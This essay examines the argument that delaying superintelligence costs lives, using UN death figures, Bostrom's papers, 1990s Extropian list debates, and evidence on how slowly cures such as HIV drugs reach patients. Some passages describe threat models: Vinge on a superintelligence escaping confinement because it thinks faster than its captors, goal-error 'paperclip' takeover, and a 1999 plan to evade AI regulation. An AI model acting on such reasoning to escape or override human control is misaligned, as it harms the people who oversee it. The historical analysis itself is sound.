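# Lives lost to delay as an argument for building superintelligence quickly

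## What is the argument that delaying superintelligence costs lives?

Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The chess computer Deep Blue falls short, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, because it was good only at chess. A machine that did better science than any scientist and had more practical wisdom and social skill than any human would qualify. Some people who expect such a mind have argued that every delay in building it costs lives. They reason that it could find cures for disease and ageing, so an earlier arrival would save people who will otherwise die waiting.

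The argument took shape among the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped to use technology to overcome the biological limits on human life. In a 1996 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for developing superintelligence as fast as possible. These writers often spoke of the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human minds appear and the future stops being predictable. For example, a machine about as able as its programmers might rewrite its own code and, within days, make discoveries that nobody could have forecast. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) also started from what is lost through delay but concluded that safety matters far more than speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considered the question for people now alive and, on many assumptions, favoured moving quickly.

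Set out in steps, the argument for speed is this:

1. People die at a known rate, at present about 170,000 a day.
2. Superintelligence would end most of those deaths.
3. Each day of delay in building superintelligence therefore costs about a day's deaths.
4. So people should build superintelligence as fast as possible.

### How many people die

The death rate is the best-documented part of the argument. The standard figures come from the United Nations and are reproduced in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024). The total for 1995 is 51,406,890 deaths, which works out to 140,841 a day, or 1.63 a second. The total for 2023, the latest year for which the UN has an estimate rather than a projection, is 61,651,608 deaths, which works out to 168,909 a day, or 1.95 a second.

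| Year | Deaths in the year | Per day | Per second | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 51,406,890 | 140,841 | 1.63 | 8.93 |
| 1996 | 51,410,955 | 140,852 | 1.63 | 8.80 |
| 2003 | 53,077,072 | 145,417 | 1.68 | 8.27 |
| 2012 | 54,794,788 | 150,123 | 1.74 | 7.61 |
| 2023 | 61,651,608 | 168,909 | 1.95 | 7.62 |
| 2025 (projection) | 63,135,984 | 172,975 | 2.00 | 7.67 |

These numbers are reliable to two or three digits at most. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) draws on 1,910 censuses, 3,189 sample surveys and the birth and death registers of 169 countries, but its compilers warn that gaps in the data remain a problem for many countries. Other widely read figures don't provide an independent check. In *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a regularly updated page, Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) give 63 million deaths for 2025, but they take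 the number from the same UN projections. Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) contains the UN estimates up to 2023, and its next update is expected in July 2027.

Older statements of the argument usually put the toll at 150,000 deaths a day. By the UN's current estimates, that figure was six or seven per cent too high for 1996, and daily deaths did not pass 150,000 until 2012. Writers in the 1990s were probably rounding up or using estimates that the UN has since revised. The figure was almost exactly right for the years around 2012, and people kept using it afterward.

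The 170,000 in Bostrom's 2026 paper is the same quantity brought up to date. It sits between the UN's 168,909 for 2023 and its projection of 170,930 for 2024. (Statistics Times also prints 170,463 for 2024, which is what the year's total comes to when one divides by 366, 2024 being a leap year.)

The death toll has grown because the population has grown, even though each person's risk of dying has fallen. Between 1995 and 2023, deaths per thousand people dropped by about 15 per cent, while the population implied by the two columns rose from roughly 5.8 to 8.1 billion. The death rate should begin to climb from the later 2020s as the world's population ages. The UN projects 251,717 deaths a day for 2050 and 336,774 for 2100. If those projections hold, many more people will die during a day of delay in the middle of the century than during a day of delay now.

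### Which deaths superintelligence would end

The claim that a superintelligence could prevent most deaths is an inference from how well it could do research. In the paper on ethical issues, Bostrom argues that it would do science better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together. Because it would be software, its owners could copy it at almost no cost and set many copies to work, and it could also improve its own source code. He expects it to quickly develop any technology that people can already foresee, including the elimination of ageing and disease. It might stop and reverse ageing through nanomedicine, which is medical treatment with machinery built at the scale of molecules. Or it might offer people uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of the structure of a person's brain, preserving their memory and personality. The argument in the 2026 paper depends only on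 the medical route. One of the paper's examples is a cure for Alzheimer's disease that regrows the patient's lost neurons.

No experiment has shown that enough intelligence would overcome ageing, and specialists were not hopeful when the argument was new. In *Old People Are People Too*, a 2007 essay calling for an all-out effort against ageing, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey conceded that most of his credentialed colleagues thought ageing far too complex to postpone substantially within the lifetime of anyone then alive. Their opinion deserves some weight, but it concerned what human researchers could do. The argument for speed depends on what researchers far more capable than humans could do, and gerontologists have no special knowledge of that.

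De Grey attributes around 90 per cent of deaths in the industrialised world, where few people now die of hunger, cold or predators, to ageing. He gives no reference for the figure, and it does not describe the world as a whole, because far more people die young in poorer countries. According to the United Nations, only 17 per cent of all deaths in 1995 came at the age of 80 or later, a share that should pass one half by the late 2050s. Ageing kills many people well before 80, so the 17 per cent figure greatly understates its share of deaths, but it does show how different the world of the 1990s was from the rich countries de Grey had in mind.

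Whether a death can be attributed to delay depends on whether the means to prevent it already exist. In 2023 slightly fewer than five million children died before the age of five, about one in twelve of all deaths. Vaccines, skilled birth attendants and nutritional supplements already exist and would prevent many of these deaths. A superintelligence might save these children too, but it isn't needed to save them. The argument is strongest for deaths from ageing, because no treatment for ageing exists.

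Even with a complete cure for ageing, people would still die from causes such as drowning, car crashes and homicide. Bostrom (2026) allows for this by assuming that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's mortality hazard, the probability per year that a living person dies, to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. He takes this to be about 0.07 per cent. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean about 5.7 million deaths a year, or a little under 16,000 a day, compared with the roughly 171,000 a day that the UN projects for 2024. On this assumption, superintelligence would prevent about nine in ten deaths, and each day of delay would mean roughly 155,000 more deaths. Bostrom calls the assumption conservative, since a superintelligence might also reduce accidents, infections and suicides.

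### From a day's delay to a day's deaths

The number of lives lost to a delay is the number of deaths per day multiplied by the length of the delay in days. At 155,000 deaths a day, a thirty-day delay loses about 4.7 million lives. These are the people who die between the date superintelligence would have arrived and the later date when it does. Someone who dies this afternoon is not among them, because superintelligence is not about to arrive this afternoon, whether or not a laboratory loses a day's work today.

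Suppose that superintelligence would arrive on 1 January 2040, and that its medicine would take another five years to test and distribute to everyone. Delaying its arrival by a day would move the end of most deaths from 1 January 2045 to 2 January 2045. The lives lost would be those of people who die during that extra day, and the UN projects about 236,000 deaths a day for 2045. Testing and distribution would take five years whenever superintelligence arrived, so they would not absorb the delay. The argument does require that a day saved today would bring the arrival forward by a day.

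The argument also makes a moral assumption, because whoever delays superintelligence does not kill anyone in the ordinary sense, but fails to bring about something that would have saved people. De Grey, who makes the same argument for ordinary research on ageing, holds that action and inaction are morally indistinguishable, and that the time between a deed and the death it causes is irrelevant. He points out that courts punish a murderer who sets a booby trap as they punish one who fires a gun. He infers that society's present inaction costs lives, even if the treatments are decades away. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can still accept the count of deaths, but will not regard a person who advises waiting as a killer.

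The last step, from the cost of delay to the greatest possible speed, leaves out launch risk, which is the probability that building or deploying superintelligence kills everyone. Bostrom describes one way this could happen: programmers make a mistake in the machine's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then space into paperclip factories. Launch risk is one kind of existential risk, which is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Another is a war with weapons so advanced that they leave no survivors. None of the four steps includes any such risk, so the conclusion holds only if building superintelligence faster leaves launch risk unchanged, or raises it too little to outweigh the lives saved.

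Another argument for speed concerns the order in which dangerous inventions arrive, and it would hold even if nobody died of old age. In the same paper, Bostrom recommends building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from the dangers of other inventions, above all advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it unaided and then face the risks of superintelligence as well.

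### People who exist and people who never will

Lives can be lost to delay in two ways. Existing people may die before the technology can help them, and people who would have existed if it had arrived sooner may never exist. In the second case no one dies, and whether anything bad has happened depends on one's moral theory.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, here those who already exist. If a catastrophe killed everyone tomorrow, someone with this view would count the years of life that roughly eight billion people had lost, but not the lives of the generations that would have followed. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so the same catastrophe would be worse by the value of every good life it prevented. The main example is total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total well-being.

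The two views also differ over births. Ritchie and Mathieu count 132 million births in 2025, compared with the 63 million deaths. A total utilitarian can offset the value of a lost life with the value of a new one, but a person-affecting thinker cannot, because a birth does not compensate the person who died.

Bostrom explained in 2003 why future people mostly don't count on a person-affecting view, even though many people will certainly exist a century from now. Any decision large enough to change the course of history also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg, so a world that builds superintelligence early would soon contain different people from a world that builds it late. Hardly anybody in the late world could complain that an earlier start would have made their life better, because they would then not have existed.

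The daily death toll that transhumanists cited in the 1990s counted existing people, while Bostrom's 2003 paper is mainly about lives that never begin. The delay in question is in settling space, and faster technological progress of any kind would help shorten it. On his most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential human lives. If computers could support conscious minds, the figure would be about 10<sup>29</sup>. About 1.7 people died each second in 2003, so even the cautious estimate is nearly six trillion times the number of actual deaths.

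A long delay would take away a larger share of the possible benefit for people now alive than for possible future people, though the numbers for future people are so much larger that they may seem the stronger reason for haste. A delay of a hundred years would outlast nearly everyone now alive, and their loss would be close to total. Because galaxies last for billions of years, the same delay would take up only a minute fraction of the time in which future people could live.

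## Who argued for speed in the 1990s, and on what grounds?

The transhumanists who called for speed in the 1990s took several of their premises from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist who feared what was coming. He presented his ideas in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arise in a single computer or a large network, through closer links between people and machines, or through biology. He expected such minds to build still more intelligent minds in less time, after which no one would be able to control progress.

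Vinge did not believe that anyone could prevent this. He argued that advances in automation bring economic and military advantages, so a government that banned the research would only ensure that someone else succeeded first. He also thought it impractical to keep a superintelligence locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly. For every minute that passed for the captors, the prisoner would have nearly two years to plan an escape. Nor did he think built-in rules would help much, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than the unrestricted ones that competitors would build.

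The result might be human extinction, and Vinge suspected worse was possible, given how people treat animals. In the best case, people might become immortal. He admitted that he would have been more comfortable if the event were a thousand years away instead of twenty. He thought people could still influence the initial conditions, much as someone who starts an avalanche can choose where it begins. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure, because humans evolved to compete in deadly ways and a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

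If superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, haste is easier to defend, because anyone who advises waiting has to explain what the extra years would be for. But inevitability is not in itself a reason to hurry.

### The call for speed and the death toll

Transhumanists argued about these questions on the Extropians email list. In *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel portrayed the Extropians as people who wanted to advance every technology at full speed, from the Internet to genetic modification, and to get rid of governments. The Singularity was a familiar subject among them. For example, Dan Clemmensen had described several ways it might happen in *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996).

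On 18 November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, told the list about an essay he had just put online, "Staring into the Singularity". In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he promised to show how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be. He also stated what he called the Interim Meaning of Life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!", but gave no reason for the hurry.

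Ten days later he sent the list a copy of a letter to a technologist whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology. In the letter, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he briefly calculated when the Singularity would come. He put the human brain at 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and the computers of the day at 10<sup>12</sup>. If computers doubled in power every eighteen months, they would close that gap in about 25 years. Machines would then take over the research. Each doubling would still take them eighteen months of subjective time, but they would think twice as fast after each one, so in calendar time the doublings would take eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half. The whole series adds up to three years, which brought him to about 2025. Yudkowsky immediately called the reasoning "totally implausible" in this simple form. He noted that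 bacteria doubling in a dish don't end up outweighing the world after four days, although he added that bacteria, unlike the machines, can't think.

It is less clear when the figure of 150,000 deaths a day entered the case. It may have been in "Staring into the Singularity" from the beginning, or Yudkowsky may have added it later, since he kept revising the essay. Readers remember the essay for its protest against that toll, but they are remembering a later version. The earliest copy that later readers have traced is from 2000, and the version in general circulation, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), dates from 27 May 2001. In its opening, as a blogger quoted it in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), Yudkowsky assumes a doubling time of two years, arrives at 2021 and adds that he would personally like to do it sooner. In the 1996 letter he had used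 eighteen months and arrived at 2025, which suggests that he reworked the text along with his estimates.

A post from 1 June 1999, *Cryonics propaganda* (Yudkowsky, 1999), is firmer evidence that Yudkowsky had the death rate in mind before the decade ended. In it he recommended an article in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, to people so used to death that only a nearby or spectacular one seemed a tragedy. He added in a footnote that he was a Singularitarian, someone who thinks the Singularity is possible and desirable and works to bring it about. He wrote that, as a Singularitarian, he knew the statistics and could snap his fingers in time to "the planetary death rate". That rate was about five deaths every three seconds in the late 1990s, though the post contains no number. Yudkowsky connected the death rate with his cause but drew no conclusion about how fast anyone should work.

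### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky ranked his own reasons in March 1999, in an exchange with a list member who signed himself den Otter. His words survive in the reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999). He described the whole altruistic argument as a supplement to a practical one, which was that without some kind of transhuman intelligence very soon, humanity was "dead meat". The altruistic argument presumably included the relief of death and suffering. The practical argument concerned a race between two inventions. One was a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself again and again. The other was nanotechnology, which he expected people to use in a war that could destroy humanity. He gave these dates:

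| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| A seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 |
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| A human becomes superintelligent | 2025 | 2040 |

The war comes before the AI in both columns, by three years in one and more than five in the other. Yudkowsky therefore put humanity's chance of survival at 30 per cent at most. If his realistic dates were right, only an unusually fast AI project could finish in time to save anybody.

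Yudkowsky set out how to run such a project in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999, revised 2000). His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. He based these dates on the need to finish before more destructive technologies arrived, and did not present them as a forecast of when AI would otherwise be built. The goal was to bring about at least one transhuman powerful enough to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. Failure meant any event that wiped out all intelligent life in the Solar System, and a war that killed billions would probably count as a partial failure. This statement of goals does not mention deaths from ageing and disease, but Yudkowsky was writing for people who already thought the Singularity desirable, so he may have felt no need to include them.

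Most of the plan is about saving time. Yudkowsky thought an artificial mind would be too complex for one team to write, so he wanted volunteers to develop the basic architecture as open-source software, much as they had developed Linux. He expected companies to adopt early versions, because an intelligent debugger would make software cheaper to produce, and then to pay for improvements. A nonprofit institute would raise money in Silicon Valley and employ people full-time. Yudkowsky also wanted his allies to oppose any regulation of AI research and, if it passed, to evade it, even if that meant moving the project to Australia or China. After he helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete because a small private team might be able to do the work.

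Yudkowsky also wanted the transition to be quick. In August 1999 Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, wrote that people would have to go through great turmoil to reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1999) disagreed in *Re: Singularity?*. He wrote that with a planetary computer network, some seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, the transition would be over before anyone had time to panic.

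That depended on a rapid climb from human-level AI to superintelligence, which some transhumanists doubted. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited comments on Vinge's idea and published them as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One commenter, the philosopher Max More, was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow at once. Yudkowsky replied in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human, since it could also search millions of possibilities in a fraction of a second and perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes.

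In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's account, each gain in intelligence lets the program improve its own code enough to produce a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* stays at a fixed value below 1, the gains shrink and add up to only 1/(1 − *r*) times the first gain. If *r* is 1 or more, they do not shrink. Yudkowsky called the point where the process becomes self-sustaining the Transcend Point. He allowed that a seed AI might stall at about the human level, but he guessed that the stall would last no more than ten years. By the dates he gave in 1999, even a ten-year stall would have lost the race, because an AI that reached the human level in 2010 might not have become superintelligent until 2020.

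Yudkowsky expected the war because he thought advancing technology was making mass destruction easier, even by accident. In July 1999 he argued that someone with a basement laboratory would eventually be able to blow up the planet. Den Otter thought this was the wrong thing to fear. He saw nanotechnology as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, while a superintelligence would be to humans as God is to monkeys. The dates were badly wrong, since 2015 passed without such a war. Mass destruction could still be getting easier. But Yudkowsky also had to know that the weapons would come before a safer AI could, and he could only guess at that.

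The race argument only supports finishing early enough to come first, with some margin for error, whereas under the death toll argument each day saved is worth about as much as the next.

### Whether care could change the outcome

A project that hurries has less time to make its machine safe. This matters only if care would make a difference, and in 1998 Yudkowsky thought it would make very little. He explained his view in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), which he posted to the Extropians list on 7 September during a discussion of Vinge's idea. When he wrote "Staring into the Singularity", he had been sure that the Powers, his term for superintelligent beings, would be ethical, and had assumed that he would therefore survive and become one. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their taking humans apart for spare atoms if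 that was efficient.

He was prepared to accept this. He argued that some generation would have to face the choice between Singularity and extinction, so there was no point in putting it off, and that humanity might give its dead ancestors' lives a meaning by creating something greater. He listed several uncertainties, including whether human life had any meaning and whether people would survive, and wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by whether their probabilities were 0 or 90 per cent. This remark is strong evidence against the idea that the death toll was his main reason for speed at that time, because a person who wants superintelligence early in order to save lives should care a great deal about whether it will kill everyone.

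Yudkowsky's confidence came from the idea that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right. In his view, humans did not know the meaning of life, but a superintelligence might, and until the answer was known, the sensible goal was to create one. *Singularity Analysis* argues that the possibility that nothing has any value cancels out when one decides how to spend one's effort. Let *p* be the probability that something matters. If nothing matters, every action has zero value, so the expected value of an action is *p* times its value if something does matter. Since *p* multiplies every option equally, it cannot change which is best, as long as it is above zero.

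That reasoning is sound, but it shows only that people should act as though something matters, not that a machine would discover what matters or care about it once it had. It also doesn't apply to the possibility that human lives matter and a superintelligence is indifferent to them. In that case the options differ enormously in value, and a launch that kills everyone is among the worst.

Den Otter replied that people could command the future if they reached superintelligence first. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, answered that he could not do so even with the complete source code of a seed AI in front of him. He claimed that external facts would shape a superintelligence far more than its starting point would. Its makers could impose their own wishes only by building in some form of insanity to shield it from the truth, he said, and that might leave the Earth bare.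 If he was right, launching sooner would be no riskier than launching after extra years of preparation. Vinge had thought the opposite, that initial conditions were the one thing people could still influence. Yudkowsky's case for speed depended on this claim about external facts more than on any date in his timetable, and he supported it only with a theory of how a self-improving mind would reason. In a 2004 post (Yudkowsky, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*), he said he had been mistaken to believe that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

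In the exchange of March 1999, Yudkowsky tried to put the burden of proof on den Otter by asking whether he was absolutely certain that morality was subjective, that his own morality was correct, that Powers based on AI would kill him and that Powers based on humans would be his friends. Yudkowsky implied that avoiding a Singularity that began with AI would make sense only if den Otter was certain of all four. This asks too much, because people can reasonably turn down a gamble without being certain that they will lose. Den Otter answered that the nature of morality made no difference to him. He said that staying alive was always a good decision, if only because it gave him more time to think about such questions, and that he would ignore an objective morality that required him to die.

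Some list members concluded that Yudkowsky did not care what happened to people. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, humanity's ultimate fate didn't matter once it had produced a superintelligence. Dale Johnstone asked Fehlinger to be more careful, and the exchange appears in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Fehlinger's description resembles the September 1998 post but doesn't fit *The Plan to Singularity*, where Yudkowsky hoped to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible.

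### Suffering and mortality

Yudkowsky also expected superintelligence to end suffering. The technologist in *Fortune* had said there was no reason for death or decay. In his letter of November 1996, Yudkowsky replied that there was no reason for pain either, since people would be able to redesign their minds, think millions of times faster and feel happy if they wanted to. That belief is a reason to want the technology early, but he didn't draw that conclusion in the letter, and in 1999 he ranked such benefits second to survival.

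Members of the list wrote more often about the risk that they or their relatives would die than about the number of deaths worldwide. In July 2001, for example, Yudkowsky, then twenty-one, wrote in *Re: life extension advocacy plans* that his worry was whether his grandparents would reach the Singularity. He told readers under forty that they were guaranteed not to die of old age, though a truck might still hit them. At least one reader, posting as Reason, did not see how he could be so sure.

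Daniel Ust came closest to counting ordinary deaths as a reason against delay. In March 2000, Yudkowsky objected to den Otter's wish to outlaw AI. He argued that somebody would eventually create AI as long as humanity survived, but that a ban could delay it until a nanotechnological catastrophe killed most people or everyone. Ust (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky: Both!*, replied that these were not the only catastrophes to consider. If you die in a car accident before anyone can preserve or upload you, he wrote, then for you the Singularity might as well never have happened. Ust made this argument about one person's death and did not multiply it by the number of people who die each day.

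Den Otter, who wanted to wait, took mortality more seriously as a reason for haste than Yudkowsky did. In another reply of September 1998 (den Otter, *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*), he called mortality the only rational reason for wanting the Singularity as soon as possible. He added that there would be much less of a rush if science could overcome ageing without a superintelligence. This is a weakness in the argument from deaths, because the better the prospects for ordinary research on ageing, the fewer people would die because of a delay.

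### Those who would have waited

Den Otter wanted humans to become superintelligent themselves, through implants and gradual uploading, before anyone built a superintelligent AI. In his first reply to *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (den Otter, 1998), he proposed that transhumanists acquire wealth, watch the relevant technologies and set up their own research facility. Later in the thread, he suggested that everyone keep a close eye on the others and upload at the same time, so that nobody would gain power over the rest.

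Yudkowsky had three objections. Enhancing the human brain would take at least a decade, because to be really effective it would have to begin in infancy, and he couldn't rely on the world surviving that long. He trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs. And the first enhanced humans would build AIs anyway, since designing a new mind would be easier than untangling an evolved one. Den Otter replied that people should ask which route was safer, not which was easier.

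He also stated the choice more clearly than anyone else in the discussion. People had to weigh the chance of a worldwide disaster during the extra years against the chance that an AI would kill everyone. If the human route took ten years longer, and each of those years carried a 5 per cent risk of a disaster that ended humanity, humanity would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving the wait. Waiting would then give it better odds only if its chance of surviving an AI-led Singularity were less than 60 per cent of its chance of surviving a human-led one. Den Otter thought people could improve the odds of waiting by moving into space, perhaps to Mars, within a decade or two.

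That comparison is useful whoever makes it, but den Otter's reasons for delay would appeal to few others. By March 1999 he was arguing that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could himself transcend. He considered any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, because one would be entirely at its mercy. On this view, every human who becomes superintelligent is a danger to everyone who has not, so his preferred route would be safe only for the people who went first.

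In October 2000, Andrew Lias, who had subscribed to the list for its debates but hesitated to call himself an Extropian, wrote that the approaching Singularity scared him. In *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* (Lias, 2000), he said he would probably lobby to prevent it, or to delay it safely, if he knew of a workable way. He feared that humanity would cease to exist instead of growing into something more capable, and he thought the list's claims about the morality and rationality of superintelligent beings had no foundation. Since he saw no way to delay the Singularity, he planned to be an early adopter and hope for the best.

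Leitl (2000), replying to Lias the same day, agreed that nobody could prevent the Singularity and said that people could at best delay it. He thought it would most likely come slightly after 2020 and would have been surprised if it had not happened by 2050. Delay did not attract him, because statistically he would be dead in about sixty years anyway. Of the possible outcomes he wrote, "Dunno, sounds good to me". If the Singularity turned out badly, he could die only once, perhaps early and unpleasantly, but briefly. If it went well, he had a real chance of immortality.

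Leitl was in effect betting his remaining sixty years for a chance at an unlimited lifespan. A man of eighty would have less to lose than Leitl did, and a small child would have more. Leitl also weighed only his own life, although a malignant Singularity would kill people who had never accepted the risk.

Lias (2000) replied the next day, disputing the claim that the worst outcome was a single death. He argued that if a technological heaven was possible, so was a technological hell, and that a malevolent superintelligence might do worse than kill people. But he too hoped for the good outcome, and admitted that he wanted to become a god. He accepted that there was no alternative to the Singularity, and preferred to move toward it deliberately and cautiously rather than stumble into it.

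The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Leitl also thought that initial conditions probably affected how a superintelligence would develop, and that if they didn't, people could only watch. He warned that the longer people waited to decide, the harder it would be to change course. That is a reason to start thinking early, but not necessarily to build early. Another member, J. R. Molloy, doubted that the public would know how far AI had come. He suggested that a secret US agency might already have nearly human-level AI and would have little interest in announcing it. Spudboy100 (2000) replied by calling Molloy a pessimist. If Molloy was right, a public campaign for delay could slow the open projects without affecting the secret ones.

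Lias wanted the list to spend the remaining time on practical questions: whether to let AIs become superintelligent before humans did, whether anyone could control them, and what would make them likely to treat people well. He thought the list was neglecting these questions because many of its members equated intelligence with rationality. He believed that greater intelligence gave a mind the capacity to be more rational but might equally give it the capacity to be more irrational. He therefore thought it naive to let a superintelligence control the future on the assumption that it would act rationally.

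## Does the daily death toll by itself show that faster is better?

Yudkowsky and den Otter could have agreed on how many people die each day and still disagreed about whether to hurry. To conclude from the death toll that faster is better, one has to assume that a day's delay in research makes superintelligence arrive a day later, that its cures reach everyone soon afterwards, and that these cures prevent deaths instead of briefly postponing them. One also has to assume that the outcome is good and that hurrying does not make a good outcome less likely.

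### Delays in research and delays in arrival

Several companies are competing to build superintelligence, so a pause by one of them may delay its arrival by less than the length of the pause. A lost day of work would mean a full day's delay if a single organisation were building it and each step had to wait for the one before. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. Suppose a company with a three-month lead stops work for a year. Its nearest rival would reach the same point after three months, so the pause would delay superintelligence by at most three months. At 155,000 preventable deaths a day, that is about 14 million deaths, compared with 57 million for a full year's delay.

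A pause that binds every company can also delay superintelligence by less time than the pause lasts. If governments stopped the training of large models while engineers went on improving chips and algorithms, developers would resume with better tools and make up some of the lost time. Bostrom counts this among the dangers of a pause, because a sudden jump in ability might be riskier than steady progress. He also warns that a moratorium politicians present as brief could become a permanent ban, in which case far more than a year's deaths would result from the delay.

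The same correction applies to people who try to speed things up. When a laboratory's staff work through the weekend, they bring superintelligence closer only if their work was holding it up. If the project was waiting for a delivery of chips, the extra work doesn't make superintelligence arrive any sooner.

### How long cures take to reach people

A medicine can exist for decades before most of the people who need it receive it. Antiretroviral drugs, which stop HIV from multiplying, began to keep patients alive for the long term when doctors started combining them in the mid-1990s. Yet deaths from AIDS did not peak until 2004, at 2.1 million a year, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026). The UN programme's estimates for later years show how slowly treatment spread:

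| Year | People with HIV | People on treatment | Share on treatment | AIDS deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 32.5 million | 7.6 million | 23% | 1.3 million |
| 2015 | 35.9 million | 16.8 million | 47% | 940,000 |
| 2020 | 38.9 million | 26.3 million | 68% | 720,000 |
| 2025 | 41.0 million | 32.1 million | 78% | 570,000 |

Interpolating between these estimates gives roughly 14 million deaths from 2010 to 2025, when effective drugs were on sale. The estimates are uncertain (the 2025 range is 430,000 to 780,000 deaths), but the slow decline is clear enough.

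Supply was only part of the difficulty. UNAIDS (2026) reported in a press release that around nine million people were still without treatment in 2025. About five million people did not know they had the virus, so they could not be treated. Death rates can also differ widely between regions with similar levels of treatment. In western and central Africa, 74 per cent of people with HIV were on treatment, compared with 80 per cent in North America and western and central Europe. But about 21 of every thousand people with HIV died of AIDS in the African region that year, compared with about four in the richer one. Late diagnosis and interrupted treatment could explain some of the gap. Progress can also reverse, and international funding for HIV programmes fell by 18 per cent in 2025.

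HIV treatment may be harder to deliver than the cures people hope for from superintelligence, because patients have to take the drugs for life. A treatment that worked in one dose would be easier to deliver. A superintelligence might also make medicine very cheap, but the medicine would still have to reach people who live far from a clinic or do not trust the one they have.

New drugs must be tested before patients can get them, and present-day AI has shortened discovery much more than testing. For example, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the protein that the drug acts on and design the molecule, which took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in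 first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reported better lung function in a trial with 71 patients. Insilico began the final stage of testing in September 2026, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*. Each of the 320 patients will take part for 52 weeks, but the whole trial should run until the end of 2029, more than twice as long as discovery took.

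Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, estimates that AI could cut the time a finished drug candidate takes to win approval from about twelve years to seven or eight, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. He said that about 40 per cent of the twelve years goes on gathering information and running operations, which AI could cut sharply. The rest goes on tests in cells, animals and patients, which he did not expect to get much faster. The wait can be longer for cancer drugs, whose three phases of trials take 10.8 years on average, according to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

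AI has saved some time in the trials themselves. Sanofi told Reuters that AI had saved it at least a year by letting it skip a dosing study for an asthma drug. The report, CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, also describes Novo Nordisk cutting its rounds of designing and testing molecules from about eight to three, and each round from eight weeks to four, which would shorten 64 weeks of early work to 12. But Waqas Haque, an oncologist who helped count the AI-enabled drugs in trials, did not expect regulators to approve them any sooner. His team found 129 candidates in March 2026, up from around 117 eight months earlier.

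AI would also save time if fewer of its drugs failed, but there is little evidence that they do. Jayatunga and colleagues examined the record of AI-focused companies, and *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their percentages. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about the usual rate. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that AI has become good at producing molecules with drug-like properties but can't yet predict which biological targets a drug should act on to help patients.

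A later, more favourable comparison, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, reports that these companies' drugs advance from phase II 45 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for the whole industry, though on limited data. The earlier count is too small to rule out an advantage of this size, because it covered only ten compounds and one more success would have raised its rate by ten percentage points.

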